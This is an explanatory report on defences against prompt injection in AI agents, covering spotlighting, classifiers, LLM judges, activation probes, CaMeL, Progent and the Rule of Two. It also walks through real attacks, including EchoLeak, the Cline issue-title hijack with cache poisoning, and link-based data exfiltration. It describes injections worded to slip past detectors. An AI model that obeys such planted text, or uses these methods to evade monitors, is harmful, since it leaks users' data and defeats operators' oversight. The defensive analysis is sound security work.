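An operator can supplement a model's training with other statistical mitigations. The usual ones mark the untrusted parts of the prompt, pass incoming text through a small classifier, ask a second language model to look for attacks, or monitor the model's internal activations. None of them gives a guarantee, but one may stop an attack that another misses. Combining them helps less the more often they miss the same attacks.

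### Marking the stranger's text

Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, alters untrusted text before the model reads it. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey instructions in text altered this way. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so the stranger's email might begin "Please^find^attached^the^invoice". Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

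The attacker still chooses the words and can try to imitate the marking. An attacker who learns the delimiters can write the closing symbol into the email, so whatever follows appears to come from the developer. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against delimiting and suggest random markers that change with every request. If the program picks k characters from a set of N, an attacker has a one in N^k chance of guessing the marker.

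"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. In a summarisation task, datamarking reduced the attack success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread encoded text, so the paper recommends encoding only for more capable models.

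These attacks were static and had a very simple goal, and the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues later beat spotlighting in 99% of cases. Hines and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They compare spotlighting to early telephone networks, which sent control tones and voices down the same line at different frequencies. Using different frequencies stopped speech from triggering the controls by accident, but hobbyists could still imitate the tones and make free calls.

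Spotlighting may work for a different reason than its designers gave. Shi and colleagues found that in their version, which inserts a special token every eight characters, most of the benefit came from breaking the attacker's words into unfamiliar fragments. They expect it to be less effective against attacks in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can represent a whole word.

### What each detector reads

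Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Small classifiers like it usually read only the incoming text, all of which the attacker writes. Without seeing the user's request, they have little basis for telling an attack from an ordinary email that asks for something.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, over two phases, to hijack a simulated email assistant. Text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks. One successful submission was a chatty note from "Nate", who reminded a colleague to send a confirmation and promised pizza and beer in return. Classifiers look much better in tests that use stock attack phrases. On AgentDojo, a simple classifier holds the attack success rate to 8%.

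Some filters detect only one kind of attack. A perplexity filter measures how unpredictable a text is, which exposes the random-looking strings that Beam Search generates. In tests on two Gemini 1.5 models, Shi and colleagues set such a filter to flag 1% of harmless emails. It detected about 70% of Beam Search attacks and none from TAP or Actor-Critic, which produce ordinary sentences.

A second language model can act as a judge. It may understand the text better than a small classifier, but the objection to using a model as a control still applies. The judge in LLMail-Inject caught 99.4% of attacks, and participants needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it as to beat the text classifiers. But a judge's performance can depend heavily on its instructions. When Shi and colleagues asked Gemini to check for injections using three different descriptions of the problem, the detection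 rate ranged from 22.8% to 81.6%.

Shi and colleagues gave one judge the untrusted text, which exposed it to injections aimed at the judge itself. It also wrongly flagged many spam emails that contained no injection, 31.1% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They suspect this happened because the judge was trained to detect harmful content, which spam can resemble.

A different judge received only the user's request and the assistant's response. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant proposes to mail a tax return, the judge can detect the mismatch without reading the stranger's email. The attacker can influence this judge only by making the hijacked assistant write something that deceives it. This judge was the strongest detector in Shi and colleagues' adaptive tests, but it may miss an attack that resembles the user's request. If the user asks the assistant to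 forward work emails, forwarding them to the attacker can look plausible.

Activation detectors read the model's internal numbers, called activations, instead of its text. Microsoft's TaskTracker records the activations before and after the model processes outside text and subtracts one set from the other. A linear probe then compares a weighted sum of the differences with a threshold to estimate whether the model's task has changed. The method does not depend on suspicious phrases, but the attacker's words still determine the second set of activations. An attacker can therefore search for a text that hijacks the model and keeps the sum below the threshold. Operators who rent a model through an online interface usually cannot read its activations, so they would have to run the detector on a separate open model.

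### When filters miss the same attacks

Suppose three filters each miss 10% of injections. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of injections pass all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three miss the same injections, 10% pass, and the second and third filters add nothing.

Misses can coincide even when the filters have no influence on one another. Suppose one attack in ten is written as a routine business request, and each filter misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Each filter's overall miss rate is still 10%:

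0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.10

But the share that passes all three is now

0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.055

This is 5.5%, or 55 times the figure for independent misses, because some attacks are hard for every filter.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that found this pattern in seven layers of defence against jailbreaks. The experiment measured the correlation φ between pairs of layers, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for identical ones. In the 15 pairs that could be measured, φ ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, correlations in that range would let 3.7% to 7.8% past both (0.01 + 0.09φ), compared with 1% for independent filters. Almost all the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, as it would in the example above. They tested jailbreaks against a single model,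 so the values for prompt injection may differ.

Detectors trained in similar ways miss similar attacks. Of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked, the three with published designs were all versions of BERT, a small language model, trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. A technique missing from one collection of known attacks is probably missing from the others. Using judges from different companies may help, but *Evaluate the Stack* notes that earlier research has also found correlated errors across companies.

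Multiplying the layers' miss rates is even less reliable against an adaptive attacker. Those rates describe attacks from a fixed collection, but an adaptive attacker tries texts against the whole stack and keeps whichever get through. The stack's security then depends on how hard such texts are to find.

The contest gives some support for layering defences. About 29,000 distinct prompts made the assistant call its sending tool correctly, but only about 3,000 of them also evaded the defence in place. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the attacks detectors caught had triggered the tool far more often than the attacks they missed. Wording bland enough to pass a detector is apparently less likely to hijack the model. Combining the defences significantly reduced the number of successful attacks, even though participants knew which defences they faced.

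Each extra filter also adds false alarms. Three filters that each flag 1% of harmless text will together flag up to 3%. Overlap between filters makes them less effective at detecting attacks together, but it also reduces their combined false alarms. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) calculates that seven jailbreak defences would refuse 81% of a set of harmless prompts if their refusals were independent, but only 60% once their overlap is counted. So a filter chosen because it catches different attacks may also reject different legitimate requests. When all seven defences ran together, they refused 83% of the prompts because they interfered with one another. That rate would make any product unusable, but the same trade-off applies to milder filters.

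### Finding 100 injections in a million documents

Injected documents are probably rare in most systems, which makes even a good detector's alerts hard to use. Suppose a company's assistant reads a million documents, 100 of which contain injections. A detector that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents will find 95 of the 100. It will also flag 9,999 of the other 999,900. The probability that a flagged document contains an injection is therefore

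95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

At two minutes per alert, one person would need more than eight working weeks to review them all. Nearly every alert would be false, and reviewers who keep finding nothing are likely to start dismissing alerts without reading them closely.

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to trigger an alert. The first and last rows below show what a lower and a higher threshold might do to the same detector:

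| Injections detected | Harmless documents flagged | Injections missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 70% | 0.01% | 30 | 100 | 41% |

The last setting produces a manageable number of alerts but misses six times as many injections as the middle one. For half the alerts to be real while the detector still catches 95 injections, it could flag only about one harmless document in 10,500. Published tests rarely use a false-alarm limit anywhere near this low. Abdelnabi and colleagues set their detectors to keep false alarms below 5%, and Shi and colleagues describe even 1% as high.

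The operator also has to decide what to do after an alert. Microsoft tells customers who use spotlighting through Prompt Shields to block unsafe content or send it to a person for review. At the middle setting, automatic blocking would remove 9,999 harmless documents, including some invoices that the user needed.

A second detector can check the first one's alerts. If it has the same 95% and 1% rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it will confirm about 90 real injections and 100 false alarms, which a person could review in a day. But false alarms also overlap. A harmless email full of instructions may trigger both detectors, and if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain. Adding the second detector also means missing more attacks, because an injection has to trigger both to raise an alert.

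### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot already had a classifier for injected instructions when the firm Aim Security found a way to steal data through Copilot. To exploit the vulnerability, known as EchoLeak or CVE-2025-32711, an attacker only had to send one email. If the recipient later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot could include confidential information in its answer in a form that sent it to the attacker without the recipient clicking on anything.

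*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the classifier would have flagged a blunt command to Copilot. The email evaded it because it was worded like a normal business request to the human recipient, much like Nate's note in the contest.

The attack also got past two rules in ordinary code. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not cover every way of writing them. The other restricted where images could load from but allowed a Microsoft service that could itself contact outside addresses. EchoLeak therefore shows that incomplete rules can fail as well as detectors, although the gaps in the rules were easier to close completely.

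Aim reported the problem in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and both published details in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the vulnerability in the wild. The case shows that skilled researchers could get past a classifier in a widely used product, but not how many cruder attacks the classifier had stopped.

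Reddy and Gujral suggest that strictly separating outside content from trusted content in the prompt could have blocked the attack. Their example puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to obey it. This technique, called delimiting, is the weakest form of spotlighting, so it might have made the attack harder but could not have ruled it out. Microsoft is more cautious in its account of its defences, published the month after the disclosure. It does not rely on blocking every injection and aims to design systems so that a successful one does no harm.

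### Gains from layers, alerts and quick updates

Layers have nevertheless produced measurable improvements. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cut its attack success rate in computer use by more than a quarter. Shi and colleagues obtained a larger reduction by adding a warning to the end of the prompt that told Gemini not to reveal private information. Against TAP's calendar attack, the rates were:

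| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained model (Gemini 2.5) | 94.6% |
| Warning with the earlier model (Gemini 2.0) | 10.8% |
| Trained model and warning | 6.2% |

Multiplying the first two rates gives 10.2%, so the combination did somewhat better than independent layers would have. But the warning accounts for most of the improvement, and it could stop a user from deliberately sending a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also caution that the warning may work less well against longer attacks than in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call.

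Detectors can also reveal an attacker who has not yet succeeded. Participants in LLMail-Inject made an average of 550 submissions each, and a company that received that many experimental emails from a stranger would have many chances to notice. A classifier that catches only 60% of attacks has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of five attacks, if its results are independent. The real chance is probably lower, because an attacker's successive attempts tend to resemble one another.

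A single alert may be lost among thousands of false ones, but several from one new sender are stronger evidence of an attack. Microsoft sends Prompt Shields alerts to its Defender security software, where a company's security team can link them to other incidents. But a harmless newsletter about prompt injection might also trigger the detector every week. A careful attacker can also avoid raising alerts by subscribing to the same product, testing emails on a private account, and sending the victim only the final version.

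Once defenders find a new attack technique, they can usually update a detector faster than a model. A change to the main model may affect everything the product does, so the developer has to test all of it again, while a detector performs only one task. In the less than six weeks between the two phases of LLMail-Inject, the organisers updated Prompt Shields, refined the judge's instructions and added a blocklist that recognised paraphrases of earlier attacks. The second phase produced fewer successful attacks, but it also had a quarter as many submissions and fewer types of task, so the updates may not explain the whole difference.

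Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAntibody*, do not retrain the model. When a user reports a missed attack, their system stores a general description of how it worked and a suitable response, such as removing the passage or asking for confirmation. In their own tests, which started with no stored descriptions, the cumulative attack success rate was 35.0% after five attacks and 6.1% after 80, or about 4% for the last 75. The system had an average of only 2.44 descriptions at the end, so most of them covered more than one attack.

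This kind of update depends on somebody noticing the attack that got through. If the assistant mails the tax return and then writes a normal summary, the user sees nothing to report, and the same email can work again on someone else.

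## Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Training and detectors cannot rule out a hijack, so a designer can assume that one has already happened and work out how much damage it could do. The procedure has four steps:

1. Assume the model will output whatever the attacker wants.
2. List every action that its tools, accounts and network connections would then permit.
3. Mark the unacceptable ones.
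4. Remove each of these, or make ordinary code check it before it happens.

The list in step 2 is the same whatever the attacker writes, so nobody has to predict which texts will hijack the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the similar principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. OpenAI also advises companies that authorization and policy controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

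### The email assistant, line by line

Suppose the user has asked the assistant only for a summary of the morning's unread mail:

| What a hijacked assistant could do | Acceptable? | What code can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the unread messages | Yes, the task requires it | Nothing needed |
| Read older mail | No | Return only this morning's unread messages |
| Open the tax return | No | Switch off file search for summaries |
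| Send a message to a stranger | No | Switch off sending for summaries, and otherwise check the list of approved recipients |
| Send a colleague a false request | No | Switch off sending for summaries, and otherwise show the user the whole message first |
| Add an image or link to the summary that carries data to an outside server | No | Display the summary as plain text |
| Leave something out of the summary or falsify it | No | No complete remedy |

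Most of these controls apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task requires. Writing a summary does not require the sending tool, so the assistant is safest without that tool during the task.

Designers can easily overlook the risk that a hijacked model will send a false request to a user's coworker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating messages within an organisation as safe. Allowing only internal messages may prevent data theft, but an attacker could still use one to get a coworker to approve a risky action or ignore a security alert.

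Even messages to the user can leak data. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a May 2026 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents email their own user without approval. When the user opened such a message, its images could send data, including download links for the user's files, to an outside server.

### How an issue title could reach Cline's publishing tokens

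Cline is an open-source programming assistant. In December 2025 its maintainers added an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort the bug reports and requests ("issues") that people file on the project's GitHub page. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw in this setup, explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could read and write files, fetch web pages and run shell commands, which let it run almost any program on the machine.

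Khan wrote a title claiming that a tool had failed and that the agent had to install a helper package before continuing. Installing the package ran a script that the attacker had chosen and the model had no chance to inspect. Claude installed the package in every attempt on Khan's copy of the project.

The agent's official permissions were narrow. In Cline's own account of the incident, Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, notes that it could read the code and edit issues but could not change the code. An attacker could get around this limit in four steps:

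1. The attacker's script fills the project's cache, a store of files shared by its automated jobs, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then deletes the legitimate entries to make room.
2. The script adds altered files under the names that the nightly release job expects.
3. The release job loads these files at about 2 a.m. and runs the attacker's code.
4. The code copies the tokens that the job uses to publish new versions of Cline. The same tokens work for the main releases.

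Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no answer and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours. A researcher at Endor Labs quoted in The Hacker News (2026) considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious.

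Nobody has shown that this person got in through an issue title. Khan demonstrated the hijack only on his own copy, but he found signs that someone had tampered with the real cache around the start of February, and he considers the issue agent the most obvious way in.

The four-step procedure would have removed the agent's shell access, since sorting issues only requires reading and commenting. Khan recommends limiting such an agent to reading files and running the few GitHub commands it needs. He also recommends separate credentials for nightly releases and no shared cache in jobs that hold publishing tokens. Cline had restricted the agent's GitHub permissions, but those permissions did not cover the cache. The list in step 2 therefore has to include everything the agent can do on the machine, which may be much more than the designer meant to allow.

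### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Checking every possible action takes time, but two simpler rules identify the most dangerous combinations of capabilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who hijacks such an agent can steal the data. Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent this is to remove one of the three, and that outside communication is usually the easiest to remove. An email assistant, for example, needs the other two because it has to read a private inbox that strangers can send mail to.

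Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that could delete mail or make a payment without leaking anything. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. For an email assistant, Meta suggests letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private data from it, or letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

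If designers apply the rule correctly, a stranger's text cannot make the agent both read private data and send it out. This requires them to know which of the properties an agent has. Cline's issue agent had a path to the publishing tokens through the shared cache, but the maintainers could have believed that it had only two of the properties, because the project's code was public and the agent held few secrets.

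### Giving the tools to a model that never reads the mail

The assistant's basic weakness is that the same model reads the stranger's message and controls the tools. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$summary`, which the privileged model can use without seeing the contents.

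For the morning summary, the privileged model has the code fetch the unread mail, pass it to the quarantined model to summarise, and display `$summary`. The stranger's passage may hijack the quarantined model and falsify the summary, but it cannot start a file search or send a message, because the model that can do these things never reads the passage.

This design protects the choice of tools but not the details of each call. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this gap using the example of a request to send Bob a document he had asked for at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

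### One request through CaMeL

DeepMind's system CaMeL closes this gap by recording where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, which looks roughly like this:

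```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

The request then passes through the following stages:

1. **Plan.** The privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone. Nothing in the email can add a line to it.
2. **First label.** An interpreter (a program that runs code line by line) fetches the email and labels `message` as untrusted.
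3. **Inherited label.** The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. Because `address` comes from `message`, the interpreter labels it as untrusted too.
4. **Policy check.** Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the user's policy lists the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

Suppose the latest email is from the stranger and gives a false address for Bob. The quarantined model may return that address, but it is not on the user's list, so the interpreter stops for the user's approval. This works even if neither model detects the false address, but the interpreter will also stop when Bob really has a new address.

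CaMeL's labels can also record who may read a piece of data, so a policy could let the assistant send the tax return only to the user's accountant. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees against prompt injection.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo. No injection succeeded within the range of attacks CaMeL was meant to stop, but it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

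CaMeL's developers also found ways to leak data from it through side channels, where an outsider learns something from how a program behaves rather than what it sends. In one attack, injected text caused an error that revealed information.

### Other ways to restrict the plan

The two-model design and CaMeL are two of the approaches that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collect in their catalogue. It contains six patterns, five of which separate untrusted data from the agent's decisions:

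| Pattern | What injected text cannot do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model chooses from a fixed set of commands and never sees the results | Influence the choice of command | Nothing through the model |
| Plan-then-execute: the model lists its tool calls before reading any untrusted data | Add a tool call | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
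| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Affect how the system treats other documents | Get its own document misclassified |
| Two models | Choose tools | Change what the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute: the model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the program | Change the data in it, unless a policy prevents this |

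The sixth pattern, context minimisation, mainly addresses injections in the user's own prompt. The system deletes the prompt once it has chosen an action, so the prompt cannot affect how the model writes its answer.

Map-reduce is a good way to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to the department, but could have done the same by submitting an ordinary invoice.

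A fixed plan helps less if the tools in it are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. A plan therefore also has to restrict which files and folders each command can access.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect plan-then-execute to reduce the utility of an email and calendar assistant only slightly in most cases. They think it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. But people do ask assistants to carry out requests contained in their mail, and a plan written before the assistant reads the mail cannot include those requests.

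### Rules that change during a task

Progent tries to accommodate such requests. It checks every tool call against a list of rules that specify the tools the agent may use and the arguments it may pass to them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, follow one request through it, in which the user asks an agent to do what Alice's email about this week's tasks says:

1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. They allow only a search for that email.
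2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The language model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.
3. An SMT solver, a program that can answer certain logical questions exactly, determines that the new rules allow more than the old ones. Progent therefore requires approval for the change.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The language model proposes limiting posts to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.
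5. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this deceives the language model into proposing a rule that allows it, the solver detects another expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse.

An injection cannot give the agent new permissions without approval. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests expanded its permissions, so a person would have few to review.

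Shi, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, without a notable loss of utility. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

These tests simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the approval step gave no protection. Although ordinary code checked every call, the 1.0% is a statistical result that depends partly on how often an injection deceived the model writing the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Automatically refusing all expansions was also safer than approving them all, but it would have prevented the agent from doing what Alice's email asked.

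A developer can instead write Progent's rules by hand, which removes the language model from the process. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the guarantee then depends on the rules being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

Developers have mostly tested these designs with static attacks, which had earlier made trained models and detectors look stronger than they were. But Shi, He and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against the model that updates Progent's rules. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran the same kind of test using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the rules.

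Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. They hoped that this would persuade the model to write a rule allowing it. The table shows average attack success rates over three runs:

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
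| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse overall than the static one. Narisetty and colleagues think the milder wording probably made the agent itself less likely to obey. They also caution that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, because they used a single template written by hand instead of an automated search.

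The results provide little evidence about email, because no attack in the office setting worked even without Progent. The small model tended to answer the user's question and ignore the injected task. Progent still reduced the share of office tasks the agent completed under attack from 56.3% to 28.5%. Across all three settings, the share fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

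This loss of utility is much larger than the one Shi, He and colleagues found with GPT-4o, perhaps because a small model writes worse rules. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools based on the same approach, and their results have not been peer reviewed. They do not claim to have shown that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. An attack that uses only the tools the rules allow has not yet been tested.

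### What companies had adopted by August 2026

The products Willison covered in his posts up to August 2026 mostly restrict outgoing connections. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this, but it is optional. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said it was "not meant for everyone" because it limits what ChatGPT can do. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably prevent data theft by a determined attacker.

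Anthropic limits Claude's tool for fetching web pages to addresses that the user typed or Claude's search tool returned. An injection therefore can't make Claude add private information to an attacker's address and visit it. Like CaMeL, this rule depends on where a value came from, but it applies only to web addresses.

The rule still let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the problem by blocking such links.

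Another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, allowed connections only to a list of approved domains, which included Anthropic's own file storage service. Researchers showed that an injection could make Cowork upload the user's files to an attacker's account there. In both cases the code enforced the rule, but the rule permitted something its developers had overlooked.

Anthropic has also moved away from human approval. From 14 August 2026, most plans for its programming agent, Claude Code, use "auto mode" by default, which decides whether an action may go ahead instead of asking the user each time. Auto mode can miss dangerous actions, so it reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

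### Harm through permitted actions

Even if the email assistant can only display a plain-text summary, the stranger can try to make it show a false account number for an invoice, so that the user pays into the wrong account. A rule cannot prevent this without blocking summaries altogether, which would make the assistant useless.

Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks that only change text. Progent does not address them either, and Meta acknowledges that its Rule of Two does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer. Similarly, if a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the recipient list and the plan will both allow the message, but text hidden in a calendar entry can still rewrite it.

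Controls also become weaker when the user lets untrusted content determine the action. A typical request is to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. The email's sender, who may be a stranger, is then supposed to influence what the assistant does. Such tasks were the most vulnerable to attack in *AutoDojo*, and Narisetty and colleagues consider them the deepest open problem for controls outside the model. A designer can limit the damage by allowing only a few actions, such as creating calendar entries but not inviting guests. Within those limits, the model still has to judge which requests are legitimate.

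Systems that label data by trust can also fail when untrusted data is labeled as trusted. CaMeL trusts the user's prompt, but a user may paste in text from a web page that contains an injection. The privileged model then receives the attacker's words as part of the request. Narisetty and colleagues describe a related risk in FIDES, another labeling system, which treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

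### When people approve everything

Designers often send difficult cases to the user. CaMeL prompts the user about unknown recipients, Progent can prompt the user about new permissions, and Meta requires supervision for agents that have all three risky properties. Careful checking can stop many attacks, but, as AWS warned, people may approve requests by reflex.

In a study that Willison quotes, Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid developers would refuse a clearly dangerous command when a permission prompt for it appeared partway through their session. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

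The study is strong evidence against asking people to approve every step of a programming task. But it comes from the company that sells auto mode, and paid testers may take less care than people protecting their own files. It also provides little evidence about how people would respond to an email assistant that asks once a week whether to send a tax return to a new address.

Even a careful user can miss an attack that the confirmation prompt does not show. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that hides confidential data in a draft email using invisible characters. They also note that reviewing a message is harder through a voice interface. Code can remove invisible characters and display the full recipient address, but it cannot determine whether a plausible message is honest.

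Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts against three recent Claude models succeeded, across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen beforehand. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell an agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop the helper from stealing data, because the request to run it looks like a normal part of the work. Khan's issue title disguised its request in much the same way.

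The model's own resistance matters most in these remaining cases, where it can reduce the number of harmful actions a tired user is asked to approve. Shi, He and colleagues tested the combination on AgentDojo with static attacks. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign 70B alone and 0.3% of the time with Progent added, even though Progent approved every expansion automatically.

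## Working out what a partial defence is worth

Controls outside the model don't prevent some harmful actions, such as putting a false statement in a summary. An operator can only make attacks that cause these actions less likely to work. The value of measures that do this depends on who is attacking, how many attempts the attacker can make and how much damage one success does.

### The case for partial defences

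Most criminals want a good return for little effort, so they choose easy targets and reuse published methods. A model that resists those methods is safe from most criminals, even if an expert could still hijack it. For each attempt, the attacker also has to write a text, get it in front of the model and risk discovery. If training cuts the success rate from 50% to 1%, the attacker needs 50 times as many attempts to reach the same number of victims, and some attackers will look for easier work.

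People don't expect other security measures to be perfect. A spam filter lets some fraudulent mail through, but a company that switched it off for that reason would be worse off. OpenAI similarly expects prompt injection to persist, as online scams do, and aims to keep making attacks harder.

### Injections found on public web pages

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion public web pages a month. Its researchers first searched for stock phrases such as "if you are an AI". This search alone would have been useless, because most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. Google's model Gemini then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged on the page, and people reviewed the results.

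Many of the real injections were pranks or self-promotion. One page had instructions for AI agents to change their tone, and others had instructions for assistants to recommend the owner's business over its rivals. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, including one who tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, all fairly crude, and several with instructions to delete every file on the user's machine. It saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques researchers had published in 2025.

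These results support the claim that most attackers are opportunists, but the method favoured that conclusion. A search that starts from stock phrases finds crude injections and misses those worded like ordinary business requests. Common Crawl also contains no private email and little social media. Malicious injections became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands.

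Later reports describe more deliberate attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes an attack on a customer of Forever Security. The firm found an AGENTS.md file, which programming agents recognise as instructions, in the customer's downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before any serious damage. The firm also reproduced the attack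 on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Another firm, Ox Security, examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 26% of the agent "skills" (add-on instructions for agents) that it flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or a related attack hidden in a tool's description. This figure does not show how common such attacks are among all skills, because it covers only the flagged ones.

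These firms sell security products, and none of the reports includes a count of people who lost anything. After Google's study, a practitioner at the security company Sophos noted in SC Media that the best-known cases were still research demonstrations and that no large company had yet suffered a widely known catastrophe.

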